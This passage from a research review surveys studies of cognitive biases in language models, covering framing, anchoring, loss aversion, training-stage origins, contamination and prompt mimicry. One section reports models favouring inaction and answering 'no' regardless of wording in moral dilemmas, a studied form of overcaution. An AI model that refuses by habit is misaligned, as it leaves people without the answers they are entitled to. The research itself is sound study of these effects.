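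They conclude that reasoning training helps with framing but has no comparable benefit for other biases. Their results for individual models fit this conclusion less neatly. QwQ-32B, the 2025 reasoning model based on Qwen2.5 32B, showed bias in only 20.0% of its answers and did better than that model on all eight biases. Its framing bias fell the most, by 22 points, but its tendency to judge people by stereotypes fell by 19. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 showed bias in 26.2% of its answers, nearly the same as Llama 3.3 70B (26.0%).

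### Longer reasoning, same answer

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, so *The Long Road to the Same Answer* also varied how much a single model could reason. The study used 30 items from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. It limited reasoning models to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens and compared each with another model, or a setting of the same model, that answered directly.

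Reasoning models were not less biased in any of the four families tested. Averaged over the families, their answers shifted more than the comparison models' answers by 3.1% of the answer scale, but this difference was within the margin of error. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts either.

The study provides little evidence about models that reason for many pages, because most of the models it tested did not follow its limits on reasoning length. GPT-5.1 (2025) used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 (both 2025) averaged over 1,000 tokens of reasoning even with a limit of zero. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) responded to the limits as intended, and it used no more than 620 tokens on average, or a few paragraphs.

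The direction of the shifts was more surprising. A positive score again means that answers shifted in the same direction as people's do, and a score of 1 would mean a shift across the whole answer scale.

| Bias | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 |
| Availability (judging by what comes easily to mind) | −0.04 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 |
| Framing | −0.34 |
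| Loss aversion | −0.59 |

Each bias had just five items, so only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable. Telling the models to restate every number before answering reduced the bias on all five anchoring items, but only by 0.015 on average.

Longer reasoning may fail to remove a bias because the same model produces both the first answer and the reasoning meant to check it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that when a model's initial answer is wrong, further reasoning often preserves the error. The model also tends to prefer its later, more elaborate answer when it compares that answer with the first.

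### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a question has a right answer. The puzzles of Hagendorff and colleagues have one, as do most of the belief questions of Bini and colleagues. A framing example from Knipper and colleagues also has one. It compares a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate to another with an 83% success rate, and subtracting 11 from 100 shows that the first is better. Reasoning should help with such questions, as it helped the models of Ge and colleagues with short gambles. It should help less with the disease problem, where neither programme is objectively better.

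Some tests also treat a preference as an error. Knipper and colleagues count a model as biased if it prefers a sure 100 coins to a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, so a model trained to maximise expected value will look unbiased on this question, while a cautious model will look biased even if its preferences are consistent.

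Studies also score bias differently. Suppose a model shifts by 0.3 in the human direction on half of the items and by 0.3 in the opposite direction on the rest. Its signed scores average to zero, while its average absolute score is 0.3. On a test that counts only human-like errors, like that of Knipper and colleagues, it would show bias in half of the cases. A model whose errors all went against the human direction would get a perfect score on that test.

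Absolute scores can also mislead when zero is not the rational result. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* notes that, on the loss aversion items, a chooser who maximised expected value would also shift, but in the opposite direction from humans. A model that reasoned its way closer to this standard would get a larger absolute score and look more biased. Loss aversion had by far the largest average shift, so it could hide improvements elsewhere in the comparison between reasoning models and the others.

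Wording probably explains much of the conflict over framing. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* argues that the choice of items alone would not reverse the effect in all seven models. But all seven answered the same five items, which came from a single template, so a peculiarity of that template could affect every item and model in the same way. Chandramouli and Gernand used different problems and found large effects in the human direction.

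The amount of explanation in a prompt can affect bias as much as the choice of model. When Knipper and colleagues added detail to their prompts and asked for a careful, objective answer, the share of answers showing availability bias fell from 28% to 13%. But the share that blamed a person's character for behaviour with other possible causes rose from 33% to as much as 48%.

### Models from 2026

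Developers have replaced most of the models in these studies. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested newer ones as agents that search a small collection of documents. The documents described fictional people and events, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. In one experiment, the first page of results always included one document supporting the right answer and another supporting a wrong one, and only their order changed. The agent could search or open a document up to three times in total before it had to answer.

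The table shows how much more often the agents gave the wrong answer when the document supporting that answer came first. Many agents declined to choose between the conflicting documents, so the last column divides the increase by the share of trials in which they did choose. This adjustment is rough because it assumes that document order did not affect how often an agent declined.

| Model | Increase in wrong answers (points) | Declined to choose | Increase among answers that made a choice (points) |
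|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 21.3 | 64% | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 16.5 | 67% | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | 15.0 | 14% | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | 26.0 | 3% | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 33.0 | 41% | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 45.5 | 8% | 49 |

In the unadjusted figures, the stronger model of each recent pair was more affected (Opus 5 more than Sonnet 5, and Sol more than Luna). But Sol's figure seems to be larger because Sol was more willing to choose. After the adjustment, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were also much less affected than the two older Claude models.

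Xiao and Yu call this effect anchoring, although it involves no number, and favouring the top result is often sensible with a real search engine. When the prompt contained all the evidence from the start, the order made no detectable difference to nine of the ten models they tested. Opus 5 went wrong mainly by not searching far enough. With the wrong document first, it never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials in which it opened a document supporting the right one, but it did so in 43% of the others. Sol, by contrast, still gave the wrong answer in 69% of the trials in which it had opened such a document.

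In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This lowered the accuracy of Haiku 4.5 by 15 points but had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The stronger of the two OpenAI models had no such advantage, as accuracy fell by 43.5 points for Luna and 42 points for Sol.

Xiao and Yu also tested for a sunk cost effect by giving agents a history of ten unproductive search steps. The agents were less likely to change their approach than after an equally long neutral history, by 15 points for Opus 5, 8 for Sonnet 5 and 7 for Haiku 4.5. But they were no more persistent when the prompt described the earlier work as their own rather than someone else's, whereas in people, responsibility for the original decision is a classic part of the effect. The agents may simply have been following the leads they already had, so the result need not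 conflict with *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which reports no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120b.

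## At which stage of training do the biases arise?

Affonso suspects that post-training explains why models from different companies differ in how much they cooperate, and Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like. To test such ideas, researchers have to follow one model through its training or change one stage at a time.

A bias may come from the human text used in pretraining. The base model should then already have it, and assistants built on that base should share it even if they were trained on different instructions. If the bias comes from the instruction data, different base models should show more similar biases after training on the same examples. If it comes from human ratings, it should appear or grow once training on those ratings begins. A bias may also arise by chance, because training uses random numbers, for instance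 to set the order of the examples. It should then change when the same training is repeated with different random numbers.

### Do base models have fewer biases?

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared base models with their tuned versions. One test measured the certainty effect, the extra appeal of a sure thing. In the control version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, both chances are four times as high, so the choice is between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. Quadrupling both chances doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility, so a rational chooser picks the same prize both times. People tend to switch to the $3,000 when it is certain. The score is the share of answers that choose the $3,000 in the treatment minus the share in the control.

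Another test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, but people often accept it because the conclusion is true. Replacing the real things with made-up words removes this influence, so the difference between the two sets of answers measures the bias. The table gives the belief scores for invalid arguments.

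| Models | Certainty: base | Certainty: tuned | Belief: base | Belief: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (2020) and davinci-003 (2022) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B (2023) | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| T5 (2020) and Flan-T5 (2022) | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

These scores suggest that the biases come from post-training, but a base model can also score low by ignoring the content of the question. The researchers also tested for the decoy effect, in which people become more likely to buy one of two products when a third is added that is similar to it but clearly worse. The GPT-3 base model almost always chose whichever product came last. Across all possible orders, a given product comes last half of the time when there are two products and a third of the time when there are three, so a model that always picks the last one scores 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17. GPT-3's two decoy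 scores were −0.15 and −0.17. On the certainty test, which always has two options, always picking the last one would give a score of exactly 0.

Mistral's base model gives another reason for doubt. Its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 after it saw a few examples of how to answer, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt. The tuned version scored about the same without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, though, so unfamiliarity with the format can't be the whole explanation.

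Instruction tuning also makes a model's choices more predictable. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, had models choose between lotteries, fitted many kinds of utility function to the choices, and checked how well the best one predicted new choices. It predicted 69.6% of them correctly for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and 93.9% for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5-7B (2024), the figures were 74.9% and 82.7%. Erratic choices can hide a bias, so tuning might reveal one that the base model already had.

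Base models are good at continuing a record of human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability each model gave to the answers people had chosen. Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Their average advantage over instruction-tuned versions was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 for Qwen2 (2024) to 0.16 for Qwen3.5 (2026).

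Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human heuristics and that reasoning training, which rewards correct answers, then overwrites them. Their result covers many kinds of task, including telling real words from invented ones, so it doesn't show that base models have any particular bias. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that human tendencies first appear in post-training.

### Swapping the instruction data

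Itzhak and colleagues designed a more direct test in *Planted in Pretraining* (2025). They chose two base models, OLMo-7B (2024) and T5-11B, because the developers had published the training data and because instruction tuning had pushed some of the models' biases in opposite directions. The certainty score went from 0.00 to −0.13 in OLMo and from 0.09 to 0.17 in T5. The belief score for valid arguments went from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5. After tuning, a believable conclusion made OLMo less likely to accept a valid argument and T5 more likely. Either the base models or the instructions could have caused the difference.

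The researchers first measured how much the bias scores depend on chance. They tuned each base model three times on its own instruction data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They then scored every version on 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues. Some scores varied widely between seeds. For example, the three OLMo versions scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias.

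The same three versions had certainty scores of −0.15, −0.02 and 0.16, which average about zero, so OLMo's original drop to −0.13 may have been due to chance. *Instructed to Bias* reports that T5's rise to 0.17 was not statistically significant either. The belief scores are a much better example of two models diverging.

The researchers then swapped the two models' fine-tuning datasets, which they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo on Flan, the collection of more than 1,000 language tasks that T5's developers had used, and T5 on Tulu-2, OLMo's collection of conversations. They again used three seeds for each combination. The table shows the average scores for five of the biases.

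| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias, framing and anchoring depended mainly on the base model. Loss aversion depended on the instruction-tuning dataset, since both models showed it after fine-tuning on Tulu-2 and neither did after fine-tuning on Flan.

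To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and checked which way of grouping the points worked best. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each point, it compares the average distance a to the other points in the same group with the average distance b to the points in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / larger of a and b

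A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. Grouping the models by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Only the grouping by base model was significantly better than chance. A program that sorted the models into two groups without any information about their training also scored 0.104.

So the base model mattered more than the instructions, but 0.104 is still a low score. On average, models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases, and for models with the same instructions the figure was about 4%. Much of the difference between any two models must have another cause, such as chance or the particular combination of base and instructions.

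The method may also have overstated the base models' influence on the biases. To save computing time, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The LoRA versions achieved at least 85% of the original tuned models' gains on a standard knowledge test, but matched their biases less closely. For instance, the fully tuned Flan-T5 had a belief score of 0.50, while the LoRA versions averaged 0.10. Across all the biases, the correlation with the original scores was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

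A check on six fully tuned models avoids this problem. Other teams had built each model from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B (both 2023), using one of two instruction collections. Grouping the models by base scored 0.096, and grouping them by instruction collection scored 0.014. However, there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the grouping by base would score highest one time in ten by chance.

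"Pretraining" in these experiments also covers a model's size and architecture, as well as the human text it was trained on. T5 and OLMo differ in all three, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. All the models are small and old by current standards, and the researchers did not test the effect of training on human ratings.

### Moral advice and the habit of saying no

Post-training seems to matter more for moral advice. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested four models from 2023 or 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. The models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide, and nine problems that set self-interest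 against the common good. People have an omission bias too, but the models favoured inaction more strongly.

The models were also more altruistic when altruism required no action. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, they chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it required none, as in staying in a job you hate that helps many people. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

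The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias people did not share. Cheung and colleagues adapted dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and asked both about doing something and about not doing it. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

A habit of saying no can look like omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests models on two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one, a friend will put down an injured deer only if you ask. In the other, the friend will do it unless you intervene. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, so it can't be choosing by the outcome. Gemma 3 12B (2025) did this in 55% of the dilemmas, Qwen3.5-9B (2026) in 27% and Gemini 2.0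 Flash (2025) in 6%. But "no" means inaction in both versions, so a model that tends to say no would score the same as one that prefers not to act.

To find the source of the two biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat assistant, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on people's answers in psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chat assistant showed both biases strongly and the other two showed neither. Centaur is a useful control because it shows that further training doesn't always produce these biases. But the comparison covers only one model family, and it can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of training on ratings.

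Ratings are a plausible cause, because someone who rates a single cautious reply cannot tell that the model would also say no to the opposite question.

OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of their newer models, so researchers can compare training stages more finely. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces a bias towards harmless options through the training of OLMo 3.1 32B. The bias stayed flat from the base model through instruction tuning, then jumped when the developers trained the model on pairs of chat replies ranked by preference. A reasoning version of OLMo 3 went through the same stages without acquiring the bias. Its pairs contrasted the work of a strong and a weak reasoner, so the content of the comparisons seems to have mattered more than the training method. The same approach would work for omission bias, though a preference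 for harmless options is not a cognitive bias.

Post-training can also change a model's attitude to risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) compares a base model with versions tuned towards different goals. When told to be risk-loving, the version tuned to be helpful, harmless and honest invested about a sixth to a quarter as much as the base model, depending on the stakes.

Training on ratings also depends on pretraining. Developers often use the ratings to train a reward model, a second network that scores the assistant's replies, and they build it from a base model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama started out favouring words about agency, such as ambition and success, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as love and friendship. More preference data narrowed the gap, but in one set of reward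 models the gap was still large after more than 630,000 preferences.

### Planted in pretraining, altered later?

Both studies by Itzhak and colleagues are consistent with the idea that pretraining creates biases and later training alters them. Instruction tuning brought out biases that had not appeared in the base models' scores, and the choice of base model affected which biases appeared and in which direction.

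It fits the moral dilemmas less well. The base version of Llama 3.1 showed neither bias, and people don't share the habit of saying no, so that habit is unlikely to come from human text. Omission bias could still have begun in pretraining, because people have it, and post-training could have strengthened it. A swap like the one between OLMo and T5 could test this if it also exchanged the data used for training on ratings.

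We could know that a bias came from human text and still not know how a model produces it. The model may have learned that people in a famous problem take the sure $3,000, or it may have learned to give extra weight to certainty, even in gambles that nobody has written about. A model could learn either from the same text. Evidence that the bias began with human ratings would leave the same two possibilities, because a rater who likes an answer rewards it however the model arrived at it.

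## Is the model reciting experiments it has read about?

A model that has only memorised the results of famous experiments should stop giving the human answer once an experiment is changed enough. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training text contains a test or its known results. Behavioural economics is especially prone to contamination because textbooks and blog posts repeat its best-known experiments, give the usual answers and explain why those answers are mistakes. Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on. Even Chandramouli and Gernand, who wrote their own framing problems, acknowledge that they can't test whether any model had already been trained on them.

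### Recall, recognition and disposition

A model could give the usual human answer to the disease problem, saving 200 lives for certain, by recalling it from training text, where it appears many times. It could also recognise the type of experiment and respond as participants are known to, even if the particular problem is new to it. Or it could have a general tendency, such as avoiding risk whenever outcomes look like gains, which affects its choices in situations nobody has studied. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts.

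| Source of the human answer | New content, same structure | Prompt names the experiment | New payoffs make the usual behaviour costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the answer | Effect disappears | Little change | Old answer persists if the wording is close to the original |
| Recognition of the experiment | Effect persists if the model still recognises the structure | Effect appears or grows | Model behaves as the original participants did |
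| General disposition | Effect persists | Little change | Model weighs the new payoffs against its disposition |

These predictions are not conclusive. For example, naming an experiment can work as a hint or an instruction, so an effect that appears only after naming doesn't prove that the model would have recognised the experiment without the name.

Some early tests changed only one word. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) gave models a solved Linda problem before a new problem of the same type, then changed "Linda" to "Bob" in the solved example. If the name made no difference, about as many answers should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. For GPT-4 Turbo (2024), 110 answers changed in one direction and 13 in the other. GPT-4o (2024) showed no clear effect when it answered directly (14 against 18), but did when it reasoned step by step (64 against 22). In a similar test with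 moral scenarios, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* found that models' answers did not consistently match people's after rewording.

### What models know about the tests

Models have learned a lot about psychological tests, though they have not necessarily memorised them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires about personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The models scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 at identifying the trait behind each item. GPT-5 (2025) filled in the missing key word in 79% of items, compared with an average of 39%. When told to aim for a particular score, GPT-5 missed it by 0.1 points on average, whereas random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

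A model can often tell what an item on a personality questionnaire measures without having read the questionnaire. For example, anyone who knows what extraversion is can see that an item about being "reserved" measures it. When models were given the questionnaire's name and an item's number and had to reproduce the item, their attempts were on average no closer to the real item than a general definition of the trait was. The evidence for word-for-word recall is therefore weak, but a model that knows what a test measures can still give the answers psychologists expect.

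Asking a model whether it recognises an experiment is easier than telling whether that knowledge affects its behaviour. Researchers disagreed about this in 2025 over an experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which models played the naming game. In this game, randomly paired players earn points for choosing the same name. The whole population of models gradually settled on one name, as human groups do. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) objected that the models might be reproducing a result they had read about. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave the best move after a success.

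Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that showing a model recognises a game doesn't prove that it draws on that knowledge when it plays. They also pointed out that a small group of committed players could overturn an established name, which shouldn't happen if the other models were following a fixed script. But they were more worried about the ultimatum game, which has a well-known human result. In informal tests in early 2024, most models' explanations gave the published literature as the basis for their ultimatum choices. Such explanations are weak evidence, but they are a good reason to be careful with the fairness results.

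Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, tested for a link between recognition and behaviour on a larger scale by asking models to name the paper behind an experiment from its materials alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) gave the exact title for 29 of 175 papers, and Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) for 5. Models that came closer to the right title for an experiment did not match its human answers significantly better, with correlations of only about 0.1. This suggests that the models were not relying on recall of particular papers. But the experiments covered everyday reasoning rather than famous biases, and a model can know what usually happens in an experiment without remembering the paper's title.

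### Naming the experiment and changing its content

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* separates the explanations better by changing the model's task instead of asking what it knows. Joy Bose built the paper's tests, called PsyAgentBench. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and the content is either the textbook version or an invented one with the same structure. For example, the invented versions replace the disease outbreak with a logistics failure, and the real quantities in the anchoring questions with made-up commodities.

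The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B (2025). The first row comes from Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people say which of three lines matches a fourth after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. The framing score is the share choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the share choosing it under the loss wording. The sunk cost score is the increase in the share who continue a project after reading about money already spent.

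| Test | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0% | 83% | 0% | 39% | 37% |
| Anchoring index | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The conformity result looks like a performance. The model conformed only when given the name, and even then it often stated the correct length before giving the group's answer. Llama 3.3 70B (2024) hardly ever conformed unless the prompt also told it to be warm, cooperative and fond of harmony. It then conformed in 46% of trials with the textbook lines but in only 4% when strings of invented symbols replaced them, as we would expect if it was recalling the famous version. Under the same instruction, gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 97% to 86%, so it seems to have acted on a more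 general idea of the experiment. The comparison between the models is imperfect because the Llama models made more mistakes with the symbols even without a group.

The framing effect also appeared only after naming. If gpt-oss-120B had been recalling the published result, the effect should have been larger in the textbook version, but it was larger in the invented one (0.79 versus 0.62). Bose points out that this doesn't rule out a more abstract kind of memory, in which the model has learned that framing experiments are supposed to produce different choices under the two wordings and applies that pattern to any story. The comparison also used only one story of each kind, so the difference may come from a peculiarity of either one.

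A change of persona supports the idea that the model was reproducing an expected result. When the prompt described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, the named framing effect reversed, to −0.32 in the textbook version and −0.46 in the invented one. That description doesn't concern gains or losses, but a model that had learned the expected result might well reverse it when playing someone who defies expectations. However, the persona also made the unnamed choices much less consistent, so part of the change did not come from recognising the experiment.

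Anchoring didn't depend on the name. The model ignored the anchor when it knew the fact and adopted it almost exactly when the quantity was invented. Bose suggests that the model may have been reasonable in the second case, even though an index of 0.95 looks like an extreme bias. When a prompt asks about a commodity that doesn't exist and contains a single number, that number is the only clue to the answer. Jhang's results for the same model fit this reading, since the model's estimates barely moved when the prompt described the anchor as random. But Jhang used real facts, so a better test would combine an invented quantity with an anchor described as random.

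The test also left out the situation in which people usually anchor, when they know something about a quantity but not enough to be sure. Bose proposes adding questions with different amounts of background knowledge. Without them, we can't tell whether the anchor's effect would shrink gradually as background knowledge increased or whether the model switches abruptly between ignoring the anchor and copying it.

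If the model were reciting every famous result, naming the experiment should also have produced a sunk cost effect. It didn't, possibly because the familiar phrase "sunk cost fallacy" already labels the human behaviour as a mistake, whereas "framing" doesn't indicate which answer is wrong. The reversed framing effect in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* is also hard to explain as recitation, although those models may not have recognised the business scenarios as framing tests.

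Except for conformity, all of these results come from one model, and Bose worked alone. The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested showed large framing effects on ordinary decision problems, so other models don't seem to need the name of the experiment to show framing. PsyAgentBench is therefore better evidence that different biases in one model can have different causes than that language models in general need that cue.

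### When the usual behaviour loses money

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, changed the payoffs of well-known games so that the usual human behaviour was no longer profitable. The study tested twelve small open models, the newest from 2025. In one version of the ultimatum game, a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing, so the best strategy was to reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it.

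Models acting as proposers rarely make the offers that would reveal how a responder decides, so Bin Tareaf gave every responder the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. When rejecting an offer earned the responder 40 points, only DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B (2025), the one model with reasoning training, behaved as the payoffs required. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-8B (2025) accepted every offer, even 10 points. Qwen2.5-14B (2024) had rejected offers below about 33 in the ordinary game, but it became more willing to accept low offers in this version.

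Bin Tareaf's (2025) clearest example of a memorised rule is Qwen3-32B. In the new version of the game, it rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have. The boundary is close to the third of the total below which people often reject. But the model had no such boundary in the ordinary game, where the human result comes from and where a memorised human rule should also have applied. The model may instead have taken the new payoff for rejection into account but underestimated it, which would also put the boundary somewhat below 40.

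The same model's behaviour in a modified prisoner's dilemma is more convincing evidence of recitation. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the better move, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. The new payoffs removed the usual reason for defecting at the end, so the model seems to have followed a familiar pattern where it made no sense. Three of the ten models with usable data showed the same late defection.

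Bin Tareaf also asked the models to identify the games, and whether they did so correctly did not predict how they behaved. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' result. A model can apply a pattern from its training text without being able to name the experiment, and the reverse is also possible.

### Copying behaviour described in the prompt

Researchers can control what a model reads in a prompt more easily than what it read in training. In *Mimicry without understanding*, Eldad Yechiam and Adi Tarabeih used prompts to study how models react to reports of human choices. They tested GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, running each model 100 times in each condition.

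One experiment used two made-up currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt stated that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and gave similar examples with other amounts. The model then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other and a sure payment in only one of them. When the sure payment was also 10 units, the model took it only if it was in the currency people preferred in 37.5% of runs. When the sure payment was 5 units, so that taking it meant giving up half the money, the model still followed this pattern in 17% of runs.

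A second experiment reversed the amounts, so that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would make that choice if the currencies were worth the same, so it reveals no preference for Tenits. The models still favoured Tenits about as much as before, and in every run GPT-4o's explanation described the choices as a sign that people preferred Tenits.

Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that models copy behaviour without understanding what it implies. However, both prompts stated that people tend to treat the two currencies differently. A reader could reasonably take the examples as illustrations of this, even though the numbers don't support that reading. The researchers didn't give the same text to people, who might have made the same inference.

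They then turned to loss aversion. The models decided whether to accept coin flips that could win $6 or lose amounts from $2 upwards. Lambda was the average of two ratios:

lambda = ½ × [6 / smallest loss refused + 6 / largest loss accepted]

A run that risked $4 but refused to risk $5 therefore had a lambda of ½ × (6/5 + 6/4) = 1.35.

In some runs, the model first read a summary of an invented experiment in which most people were either loss averse or the opposite. GPT-4o's average lambda was about 1.24 after the loss-averse version and 1.07 after the other. Qwen's was 1.74 and about 0.93. Describing the experiment as very large (10,583 people) or very small (43 people) made almost no difference, though a careful reader would give less weight to the small one.

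In the last experiment, the models read the abstract of a real paper from the dispute over how loss averse people are. GPT-4o's lambda was 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, which reports strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after one by Yechiam and Zeif, which reports almost none. With no abstract, it was 1.09. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead of the abstracts, the range narrowed to 1.08 to 1.52. Qwen's lambda varied much less. It was 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

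By this formula, someone who accepts every flip with a positive expected value but refuses the even bet of $6 against $6 gets a lambda of 1.10, and someone who also accepts the even bet gets 0.93. So GPT-4o was hardly loss averse without an abstract or after the one by Yechiam and Zeif. Only the first abstract had a large effect. The average lambda after it was 1.79, close to the score of a run that would risk $3 but not $4 to win $6.

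GPT-4o may have been competently following instructions in this experiment rather than absorbing a bias. The prompts with an abstract told it to answer "using *only* the information provided below". If a user hands over a paper about how people gamble and says to use nothing else, the most natural interpretation is that they want to know how those people would choose. The runs without an abstract also lacked this instruction, so comparing 1.79 with 1.09 doesn't separate the effect of the abstract from the effect of the instruction.

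The instruction can't explain the whole effect, because both models still showed one in the experiment with the invented results, which didn't include the instruction. But GPT-4o's effect was much smaller in that experiment. It also shrank when the model judged all the gambles together instead of one at a time. In that version, the reported behaviour only affected its response to the even bet, where copying people costs nothing on average.

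Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies for language models. But their experiments tested the effect of text in a prompt, and similar text in GPT-4o's training data doesn't seem to have had the same effect. That data almost certainly included many statements that people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, yet without an abstract in the prompt, GPT-4o's lambda was 1.09, meaning it weighted losses and gains almost equally.

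Experiments that vary the training text would give more direct evidence. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' score for misaligned behaviour (behaviour their developers wouldn't want) from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened the effect but did not remove it. So descriptions of behaviour in training text can change how a model acts, at least when they describe AI. Researchers could similarly add or remove papers on loss aversion and then measure lambda.

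### Safeguards for new tests

Hagendorff and colleagues criticise many studies for copying the original wording of psychology experiments. They recommend many versions of each task, with new wording, characters and orders of events, and suggest generating the problems with a program where possible. The original is still worth including, because a large gap between results on the famous version and the new ones suggests that the model is recalling it. Each type of content should also appear in several stories, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd scenario.

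It isn't clear how new a problem has to be. Barrie and Törnberg argue that a model will often recognise a disguised game, and that only a completely new one would avoid this. But a new game has no published human results, so researchers would have to test people on it as well. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that prior exposure also significantly affects human performance in cognitive tests, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to play as theory predicts. Ideally, the human comparison group would include people who have studied the experiments and people who haven't.

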